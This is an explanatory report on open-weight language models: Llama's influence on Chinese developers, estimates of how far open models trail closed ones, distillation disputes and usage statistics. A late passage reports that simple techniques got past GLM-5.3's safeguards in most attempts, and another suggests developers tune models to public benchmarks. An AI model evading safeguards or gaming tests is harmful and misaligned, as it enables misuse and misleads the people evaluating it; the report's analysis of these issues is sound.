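Llama's clearest benefit to Meta was influence. Nolan writes that the models gave the company sway over the wider AI industry even while rivals earned more by selling access to theirs. For example, an outside developer wrote the program llama.cpp in March 2023 to run the first LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Volunteers have improved it ever since, and both Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open run on it. Meta got years of this work without paying for it, as did Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models can also run on llama.cpp.

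There is much less evidence that outsiders made Meta's models more capable. Llama 4 failed despite two years of public enthusiasm for Llama. Meta spent nine months rebuilding its training methods and data to produce Muse Spark, and it reports that the result matched Llama 4 Maverick, the better of the two released Llama 4 models, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta may have drawn on other people's published research, including Chinese work. But it achieved that improvement after hiring expensive researchers, whom it still needed despite the earlier savings from openness.

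Openness did not keep Meta competitive, which was how Meta had hoped to avoid depending on other companies' closed models. By early 2026 its best published model was far behind those models, and Meta's own spending closed most of the gap. Nobody can tell how Meta would have fared if it had kept Llama closed from the start. A closed Llama might have been less popular and attracted fewer researchers and less outside software.

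Meta's reputation among developers suffered from the Llama 4 benchmarks and then from the closed Muse Spark, but it seems to have recovered quickly. Hugging Face, which has a business interest in open models because it hosts them, greeted Glimmer as the return of the "OGs [originals] of open source LLMs".

Meta probably gave up only modest sales in the Llama years, since it had no established business selling models and Llama was rarely the best model available. It could be giving up much more now. Meta also loses training data when it publishes a model. According to Vercel, which resells access to AI models, Meta offers a cheaper version of its API to customers who let it train on their requests and the model's answers. Someone who runs Muse Spark Open on their own computer sends Meta none of this data.

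Meta also gave its competitors, including developers in China, a free starting point. Some Chinese developers built on Llama, and Chinese companies now publish models that beat Meta's open model at coding. Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes that, because he wants open-source AI to remain centred in the United States.

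## Did Llama help Chinese developers catch up?

Chinese developers could download Llama starting in 2023. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks how open models perform and spread, the best Chinese open-weight models had overtaken the best American ones by December 2024.

How much Llama helped Chinese developers catch up depends on what they borrowed from it. They could start from its weights, copy its design, learn from Meta's papers, or use the software that programmers had written for it. Starting from the weights saves the most work, because they are already trained. A design is only a plan for a network, which the developer still has to train.

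### Llama's weights

Many Chinese companies that rushed to compete with ChatGPT first built on Llama, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Fine-tuning Llama quickly gave them a usable model, but to get a much better one, they had to either wait for Meta to release one or train their own.

In the best-known later case, the help went mostly from a Chinese developer to Llama. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It also fine-tuned smaller Llama and Qwen models on R1's answers, a method called distillation, and published the results. Two of these models, a Llama with 70 billion weights and a Qwen with 32 billion, beat OpenAI's o1-mini at maths and coding, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

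These models don't show how DeepSeek built R1, because they were trained on R1's output after it was built. DeepSeek could also have made such models without Llama, since the Qwen version worked well with fewer than half as many weights. By Lambert and Brand's count, people had downloaded the 32-billion-weight Qwen version 24.7 million times and the 70-billion-weight Llama version 4.6 million times by May 2026.

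### The dispute over Yi

The start-up 01.AI, which the AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee founded in June 2023, released a model called Yi-34B that November. A developer posting on Hugging Face as ehartford pointed out that Yi had exactly Llama's design, apart from the names of two tensors, or blocks of weights. Software uses these names to find each block, so tools written for Llama did not work with Yi, and ehartford asked 01.AI to change the names. The company's open-source director apologised and said the team had renamed parts of the code during its experiments and forgotten to change them back.

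The exchange was friendly but grew into a scandal. Some news outlets accused 01.AI of hiding where its model came from. According to TechNode (2023), the company replied that its design followed the proven structure of GPT. On Hugging Face, people argued about whether matching Llama's format would bring Yi under Llama 2's licence, with its limit of 700 million users. Someone who had helped add Llama to Hugging Face's code library answered that the licence did not cover the library's code. In South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*, the developer who had started the exchange called sharing designs "normal for us".

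01.AI acknowledged in *Yi* (2024) that it had based its model's code on Llama's, but it trained the model from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. In February 2024 the *New York Times* reported that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology by training its system with new data, which wrongly suggests that the company started from Llama's weights. 01.AI credited Yi's performance mainly to the quality of its pretraining data. Its engineers also checked each of the fewer than 10,000 conversations they used for fine-tuning.

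EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains open models, called the newspaper's account a misreading. It pointed out that Meta had invented none of the parts that distinguished Llama 2 from the original transformer, the 2017 Google design behind nearly all language models. Google researchers had published several of them. Another, a method for tracking the distance between tokens, came from the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology in 2021. Meta said almost nothing useful about Llama 2's training data and did not release its training code, so 01.AI had to build its own dataset and write its own code.

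### Copying a design that works

EleutherAI is right that Llama contained no secret parts, but it understates the value of knowing which parts to combine. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers tested many proposed changes to the transformer in the same software and found that most did not improve it. A team designing a model in early 2023 had a long list of published ideas, many of them useless. Meta had spent the money to show that one combination worked at large scale.

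Alibaba's researchers openly drew on Llama. In *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had adopted Llama's approach because many people considered it the best open model. They made some changes, such as adding adjustable constants to one part of the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens. They also followed Meta's papers in splitting numbers into single digits, so that a model reads 1984 as four tokens. They started with a vocabulary of tokens that OpenAI had published and added Chinese characters and words. DeepSeek also acknowledged drawing on Llama in its first language-model paper.

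Qwen's results were very different from Llama's, however. The scores below come from Bai and colleagues.

| Test | Qwen, 14 billion weights | Llama 2, 13 billion | Llama 2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in English (MMLU) | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 72.1 | 41.4 | 50.1 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 24.8 | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 32.3 | 18.9 | 29.9 |

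Qwen beat the Llama model of about its own size on all four tests, and beat a Llama model five times as large on three of them. Llama's design could not have given Alibaba a lead over Llama, and Qwen's design was very similar, so most of the difference probably came from Alibaba's data and training. Alibaba had mixed examples of people's requests and good answers into the training text, which may have helped Qwen on tests like these.

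### The software around Llama

Programmers wrote a lot of software for running and fine-tuning Llama, and all of it worked immediately with any model that matched Llama's format. This was why ehartford wanted the labels changed. Compatibility with this software helped Chinese developers reach users more than it helped them build better models.

Türkoğlu measured how much code models share in Hugging Face's main library, which covers 164 language model designs. Programmers had reused 288 core blocks of code from one model in another. Of these, 80 came from Llama and appear in 47 other designs. DeepSeek-V3 came next, with 13 blocks. The attention code in Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025, differs from Llama's by two added lines, two changed lines and an optional setting.

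These counts exaggerate Llama's influence on the models. Since about 2024 the library's maintainers have encouraged programmers to write each new model as an edit of an older one, so programmers reuse code even when a model's developers designed it independently. Türkoğlu also warns that changing two lines of code can matter a great deal in training.

### What DeepSeek worked out for itself

By 2024 copying Llama was so common in China that an interviewer asked DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, why his company didn't do it. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of the interview, Liang replied that Llama's structure was a reasonable choice for a company that wanted to launch products quickly, but that DeepSeek wanted to reach AGI with limited resources and needed more efficient designs. He thought Llama's structure was two generations behind the world's best in training and running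 costs. Liang had a rival design to promote, but DeepSeek had already shown real savings.

DeepSeek developed a new attention method, *multi-head latent attention*, that saves memory. As a model generates text, it stores numbers about every earlier token so that it can refer back to them, and in long texts these take up a lot of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version that needs only 5% to 13% as much memory as the standard method, although Llama 2's largest model already saved some of that memory with a different technique. A young researcher at DeepSeek came up with the idea for multi-head latent attention, and a team spent months making it work.

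DeepSeek also improved on a design called *mixture of experts*. In an ordinary model, every weight is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The idea came from outside China, and Mistral had already used it in an open model. DeepSeek used more, smaller experts and had a few shared ones process every token. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, whereas the largest Llama 3.1 model uses all 405 billion of its weights.

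R1's reasoning came from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a task and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from DeepSeek's own V3 model. They gave it problems with answers that a program could check, and did not show it how people would solve them. According to the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program then gave each one points for a correct result and for following the required format. The training method compared each answer with the others in its group:

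*advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores*

Suppose all 16 answers follow the format but only four are correct. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the four correct ones. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the question has no effect on training. DeepSeek had designed this method to use less compute than the usual one.

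DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 entirely this way. On a hard American maths competition, the share of questions it got right on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It began to write longer answers, check its own work and try other approaches, though nobody had given it examples of these. But it also mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added more training stages for the version it released.

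None of this came from Llama. OpenAI's o1, a closed model, was a more obvious American source for the idea that long reasoning could improve a model's answers so much. DeepSeek may also have gained from training on closed models' outputs, which is a separate dispute.

### Catching up without Llama

Chinese developers would probably have reached the level of DeepSeek's R1 without Llama, perhaps some months later. The most important steps toward R1 were DeepSeek's own or came from published research unrelated to Meta. Chinese companies also collected their own data and paid for their own training. Their lead over American open models grew after Llama 4's disappointing release in 2025, which suggests that their progress did not depend on Llama.

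The delay would have been longer in 2023. 01.AI published a strong model about five months after its founding, which would have been much harder if it had needed to work out its own design and persuade toolmakers to support it. Engineers who practised on Llama that year may also have used what they learned in later models. A well-known free model also gave Chinese teams a standard to beat, as Alibaba's comparison tables show.

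Any estimate of how much Llama helped is guesswork, because every Chinese developer had access to it and there is no similar group without it for comparison. Mistral's popular 2023 open model is the obvious substitute, but it is hard to separate from Llama because its code in Hugging Face's library is a slightly altered version of Llama's. The people who know most also have reasons to slant their accounts, since 01.AI gained by understating how much it relied on Llama and Meta by exaggerating how much it helped others.

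Llama may have influenced Chinese companies' decision to release their models openly more than their ability to build them. Meta had shown that a company could win developers around the world by giving a model away, and Liang described open source as a way to earn respect. Nobody can measure this effect, but if Llama had been closed, Chinese companies might have built models almost as good and released fewer of them for the rest of the world to download.

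### Two readings of R1

DeepSeek launched R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, DeepSeek's app topped the free download charts on Apple's app store in both China and the United States, Yicai Global reported. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at maths and reasoning, and DeepSeek seemed to have spent far less and used far fewer chips than its American rivals. Investors panicked and sold Nvidia shares.

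In a post copied by Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that DeepSeek's R1 showed that "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones," not that China was overtaking the United States, as many people had concluded. He argued that DeepSeek had built new ideas on top of other people's work, and that everyone could now build on DeepSeek's. Goldman (2025), in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*, also treated R1 as a victory for openness.

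Taken literally, both readings were wrong. R1 matched a model OpenAI had already released, and the best American closed models have stayed ahead since. LeCun also used "open source" loosely, since DeepSeek published R1's weights but only samples of its training data.

LeCun was right that DeepSeek had benefited from open work, but the examples he gave were PyTorch and Llama, both from Meta. PyTorch is a general toolkit for building neural networks and is older than Llama, so DeepSeek would have had it anyway. He also left out that DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within months, although OpenAI had published neither the model's weights nor the details of its training. This complicates his argument, because OpenAI's secrecy did little to hold DeepSeek back. Liang had said in his 2024 interview that closed models give a company only temporary protection.

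Later events favour a mixture of the two readings. Openness alone does not explain the Chinese companies' success, because American companies also released open models and had fallen behind in making them by December 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues found that 22 models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open model that month on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. American companies stayed narrowly ahead of all of them by keeping their best models closed.

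Other Chinese companies soon followed DeepSeek's example. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) traces much of the progress of open models in 2025 back to R1.

### American developers respond

American researchers soon came to depend on Chinese models, much as Chinese developers had once depended on Llama. After R1, many American researchers studied reinforcement learning, mostly on Alibaba's Qwen, because it was good at maths and code.

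This worried Nathan Lambert, who published an appeal called The ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in August 2025. He argued that China had at least five laboratories publishing models as good as or better than the best American open one, while the United States relied almost entirely on Meta. He called for several American laboratories devoted to open models, each with at least 10,000 advanced chips, and for leading models within 6 to 12 months. He warned against spreading the money over many small projects, because no single project would have enough compute.

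The signatories included well-known academics and a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Some had a professional interest in the outcome, including Hugging Face's chief executive, a research director at Nvidia, and the head of Ai2, the non-profit that makes OLMo. But Meinhardt and colleagues' leaderboard count supports the appeal's main complaint.

The same month, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. A model takes far longer than a month to prepare, so the appeal cannot have prompted gpt-oss. The success of R1 seven months earlier could have prompted it, though the timing is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives.

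Nvidia was already publishing the Nemotron family of models. By November 2025 the ATOM Project considered Nvidia arguably the leading American developer of open models since Llama 4, and credited it with releasing more of its training data. One small Nemotron model matched or beat Chinese models of its size. Nvidia has a good commercial reason to give models away because people who run them need chips.

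Both American companies found plenty of users for their open models. Lambert and Brand compared new models' downloads with those of similarly sized models at the same age. Six months after its release, gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its size class. A Nemotron model of about the same size had 11 times as many as the tenth-ranked model after two months. Neither had much competition, since the next most downloaded model in that class was an old one from Mistral.

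American laboratories were slower to produce open models as good as the Chinese ones. The ATOM Project counted about 20 American laboratories publishing good open models by November 2025, roughly as many as in China, but many of the American ones released only small models or attached stricter licences. Meta returned to open weights 14 months after the appeal with a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, but it still trailed the best Chinese open models at coding.

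## How far behind closed models are open-weight models?

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. On one general index, it was about three months behind the closed models. Other estimates from 2026 range from two to ten months, mostly because people measured different things.

### Working out a lag

For any score *s* on a test:

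*lag at s = date an open-weight model first reached s − date a closed model first reached s*

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the lag using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, on 1 September, 64 days earlier.

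Part of a lag can be time the developer chose to wait before releasing the weights. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and the lag measured from that day is only 52 days. Meta waited longer with Muse Spark 1.2, releasing the weights 66 days after it had promised them.

By 3 December K3.1 Pro's lag had risen to 93 days, although neither model had changed. This second figure is the time since closed models first matched today's best open model. It grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it drops. Measuring it on the day of a big open release therefore gives an unusually small number.

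### Months and points

The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which put K3.1 Pro 31 points behind. The two gaps are related:

*gap in points = lag × closed models' average gain per day over that time*

Closed models had gained about a third of a point a day for 93 days. If they had improved twice as fast, the same 93-day lag would have meant a gap of 62 points. If both closed and open models stopped improving, the gap would stay at 31 points while the lag kept growing.

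Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for task length. It uses data from METR, an organisation that estimates the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and favours open source, found that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models could manage was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models could. If that length doubled every 2.75 months, the same lag would mean that closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as open models could.

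In late 2026 the gap in points grew while the gap in time barely changed. On 1 September the best open model was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's other general scale, the Intelligence Index, according to Mozilla. By early December K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Raschka's measure of the lag was 95 days when Moonshot published its previous model, Kimi K3, and 93 days on 3 December. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in the Intelligence Index from time to time, so the growth in points may partly reflect those changes.

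### How the main estimates work

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better than it. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three in Epoch AI's study of 2023 to October 2025.

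This method favors open models. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as caught up if it outscored the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open model's original score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models on a few simulated computer networks. On one that requires 32 steps to attack and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far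 as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI is less confident in the network result because it had few networks to test on.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, borrows a method from exam scoring. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It then finds the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task that best fit the results, using this rule:

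*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))*

In CAISI's April 2026 tests, the ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, was close to that of GPT-5, a closed model that had come out eight months earlier. CAISI scores ability on a scale where an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of completing a task. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That gap multiplies the odds by roughly 13, so GPT-5.5 would complete about 93% of the tasks at which DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance. CAISI was comparing American models with Chinese ones, but here the American models were closed and the Chinese one was open.

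Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162, while the closed leaders had reached 171. They warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

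The table gives each model's lag at release, except for GLM-5.3, whose lag Barry measured in October. The lags for K3.1 Pro and Ergo end on the day their weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Tests | Closed model at a similar level | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months | AISI |
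| Amazon Ergo | General | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| GLM-5.2 | General | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | GPT-5 | About 8 months | CAISI |

The general result for GLM-5.2 comes from a separate CAISI assessment. The hacking result for Kimi comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which used three new simulated networks. Neither Kimi nor Claude Mythos 5 completed the hardest network.

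### Which open models are best?

Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to the best closed models at some kinds of work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that in October it also beat Astra, Meta's closed Muse Wonder, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on the Intelligence Index. But Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's general index that month, so Kimi's win over it depended on the choice of index.

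GLM-5.3 is strongest at programming. KrASIA, a business news site, reported that it came second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects.

Alibaba's Qwen family is harder to classify because the company keeps some of its strongest models closed. In Epoch AI's spring 2026 data, Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba sold only through an API, scored 149. That was slightly below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 152 and was free for anyone to download.

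Raschka ranks Amazon's Ergo first among American open-weight models, with 323 points. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, less than seven weeks after Meta claimed first place for Muse Spark Open. Ergo is 14 points, or about three months, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Why one model can be two months behind or eight

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro is behind the leading closed models differ by a factor of four. The tests DeepSeek chose put the gap at about two months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart that uses the Intelligence Index, gives 2.2 months. AISI's short hacking tasks give five months, and CAISI's tests give eight. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

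CAISI's results show where the difference comes from.

| Test | Tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (OTIS-AIME-2025) | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Shared with a few outsiders | 79% | 46% |

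One possible reason is that developers train their models to do well on public tests. They can practise on similar problems or, less honestly, on the test questions themselves. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public ones and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI also cites evidence that open models do worse on private tests, and thinks it plausible that their developers put more effort into the public ones. They have a reason to, since good scores advertise their models for free.

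Old tests can also hide the gap. Once two models answer nearly every maths question correctly, the test can't show how much better one of them is. In CAISI's table the easiest tests are also public, so these results alone can't separate the effect of practice on public questions from the effect of easy questions. One remedy is to change the tests over time. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, divides the history of open models into eras and judges the earliest era by the benchmarks that mattered then.

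Rankings based on people's preferences can mislead for a different reason, which is that most people on Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, ask for things far easier than the hardest tests do. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Arena users preferred its answers to those of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported a test involving 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

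Unreleased models also bias the figure. If a closed laboratory finishes a model two months before selling it, the true lag is two months longer than the lag measured from release dates. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected cybersecurity defenders, so comparisons of generally available models leave it out. But open developers also finish models before publishing them, so the net effect depends on which group waits longer.

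A few other biases make open models look weaker than they are. AISI did not adjust its test setup for the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, although a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. With equal budgets, the cheaper model could have made many more attempts.

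Safeguards also matter, because the British and American institutes switched them off on the closed models to measure their full hacking ability, which ordinary customers can't do. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while none of them worked on protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that the safeguards on recent open models were easy to get past. A criminal might therefore find an open model more useful than a closed one that is six months ahead.

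The strongest of these biases make the lag in general ability look shorter than it is, especially in figures taken from public benchmarks on release day. For most of 2026, a lag of four to eight months fits the evidence better than one of two or three.

### How much does distillation explain?

A lag of a few months gives trailing developers time to train on the leading models' answers, a practice called distillation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

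American companies had made the same complaint earlier. In February Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Account records can show who sent requests and how many, but not how much the answers improved anyone's model. The number of exchanges also doesn't predict success well, since the leading Chinese models during 2026 came from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, not MiniMax.

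In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, and Mark Zuckerberg defends it too. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. The dispute is therefore partly about broken contracts and false accounts, which a company could object to even if the training method were lawful.

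Sources with an interest in the answer disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said the US government saw distillation as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Kimi K3's uneven results might be a sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation could explain why K3 was so weak at hacking. This would make sense if K3 was trained on the outputs of American models with strong safeguards, because models that refuse to write attack code produce no examples of it to learn from.

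Later models make that explanation less convincing. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks much as Mythos Preview could, although Z.ai could hardly have trained on Mythos Preview's output, since only selected partners could use that model. Z.ai presents GLM-5.3's hacking skills as a by-product of training it to write code. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks. It has the same underlying model as K3 but received much more training afterwards, and Moonshot attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work. Outsiders can't check whether a closed model also supplied some of the training examples or graded some of the answers.

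Researchers could measure the effect of distillation by training the same model twice, once with a rival's outputs and once without. The Chinese companies could afford to try this on a small model, but they have little reason to publish the result. Without such a test, it is safer to conclude that distillation is one factor among several. It probably saved Chinese developers time and money, particularly in teaching their models what a good answer looks like. It doesn't account for the efficient designs and training methods that DeepSeek developed and published, which other developers have since used.

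### If the lag stays the same

The lag may not be shrinking. In June, Dborin (2026) reported in *Prediction* that the average lag over 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures had stayed flat at just under five months. Dborin also fitted a straight line to the lag on one measure, the Intelligence Index, which implied that it would reach zero around 3 December, but did not take that forecast seriously because the average was flat. Raschka measured the lag on 3 December using a different measure, the Progress Index, and got 93 days. AISI's latest results also suggest that the lag in hacking has broadly held since July.

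If the lag stayed at five months, closed models would always be ahead, but the leading company would have each new ability to itself for only five months before anyone could download something similar. It would have to keep improving its models to sell anything that open models didn't offer. The newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

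If the lag stayed constant, the United States would have access to each ability five months early. AISI sees this time as a chance for defenders to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download an equally capable model. The head start does little good if nobody uses it, and it matters less for easier work. Mozilla found that open and closed models could both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, so a hospital that wants summaries of its notes may not care who has the best model.

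A five-month lead could matter far more if AI progress sped up. With the length of tasks AI can complete doubling every 5.5 months, a model five months ahead can complete tasks almost twice as long. If that length doubled every month, the same lead would mean tasks 32 times as long. A government that expects AI to start improving itself quickly would therefore have reason to care about a lead that looks small today.

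How long the lead would last also depends on why the followers are behind. If the American laboratories paused, Chinese developers who were making progress independently would catch up within about five months and could then move ahead. Developers who relied on distillation, which means training on the outputs of stronger models, would slow down soon after those models stopped improving. Keeping the best models private would hold back developers who rely on distillation much more than independent ones.

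Open developers could also fall further behind. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed laboratories may gain an advantage by training continuously on user feedback, which open developers get much less of. It also argues that the long-term gap depends more on economics than on ability. Somebody has to pay for each new open model, and matching closed models costs more as those models become more expensive to build.

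## Who uses open-weight models?

Many jobs don't need the best model available, and an open-weight model a few months behind it usually costs much less. Users of open-weight models are hard to count because developers can't see who runs the weights after downloading them. Researchers rely on partial records: downloads, modified models that people upload, traffic through shared services, and scientific papers that name the model used.

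### Downloads and derivative models

Meinhardt and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen passed Llama in September 2025 to become the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand counted 325.4 million downloads for Qwen and 323.7 million for Llama at that point. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million downloads, about twice Llama's 476 million. Chinese models together had 1.15 billion, American models 723 million and European models 163 million.

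Those totals give Chinese models a share of 56%. But Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers received only 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American developers at 15.8%. The two counts cover different periods and different models. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 prominent language models, while Meinhardt and colleagues included every model on the site, even small ones that only sort text or recognise images.

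Neither figure is a count of users. Hugging Face records a download whenever a computer requests a model's files, even if the request comes from a bot or an automatic test. Programmers often set up tests that fetch a small model each time somebody changes the code. If one team's tests run 100 times a day, they add 36,500 downloads a year without anyone using the model.

Automatic requests inflate download figures most for small models, because they are quick to download and need little computing power to run. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Part of Qwen's lead therefore comes from the number of small models Alibaba publishes.

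Other errors make the counts too low. A bank could download a model once, copy it to a hundred servers and use it to answer millions of customers, and Hugging Face would record one download. Cloud companies keep their own copies of popular models. Developers can also download models from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, which these totals exclude.

Making a derivative of a model takes more effort than downloading it, so derivatives are better evidence of use than downloads. In September 2025, 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Lambert and Brand put the Chinese share at 70% in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. Alibaba's Qwen alone had 69%, almost the entire Chinese share. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026.

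Derivative counts include only models that people upload publicly and label with the name of the original, so they leave out a version of Qwen that a company fine-tunes and keeps private. They also give a student's exercise the same weight as a model that supports a large business, provided a handful of people download the exercise.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

Token counts come closer to measuring actual use, because a model has to run to process tokens. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers the 3.13 quadrillion tokens that the service handled from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. According to OpenRouter, this share rose because the use of agents (programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task) grew rapidly early in the year, and open-weight models then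 became good enough to power them.

Seven of the ten largest open-weight developers on OpenRouter were Chinese, and over the year they accounted for 83% of open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). DeepSeek alone had 46%. Llama's share of open-weight traffic on the platform has fallen from a third to less than 0.1%, according to 爱范儿's *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (2026). Llama was still second in total downloads on Hugging Face in March 2026 because old downloads stay in the total after people stop using a model.

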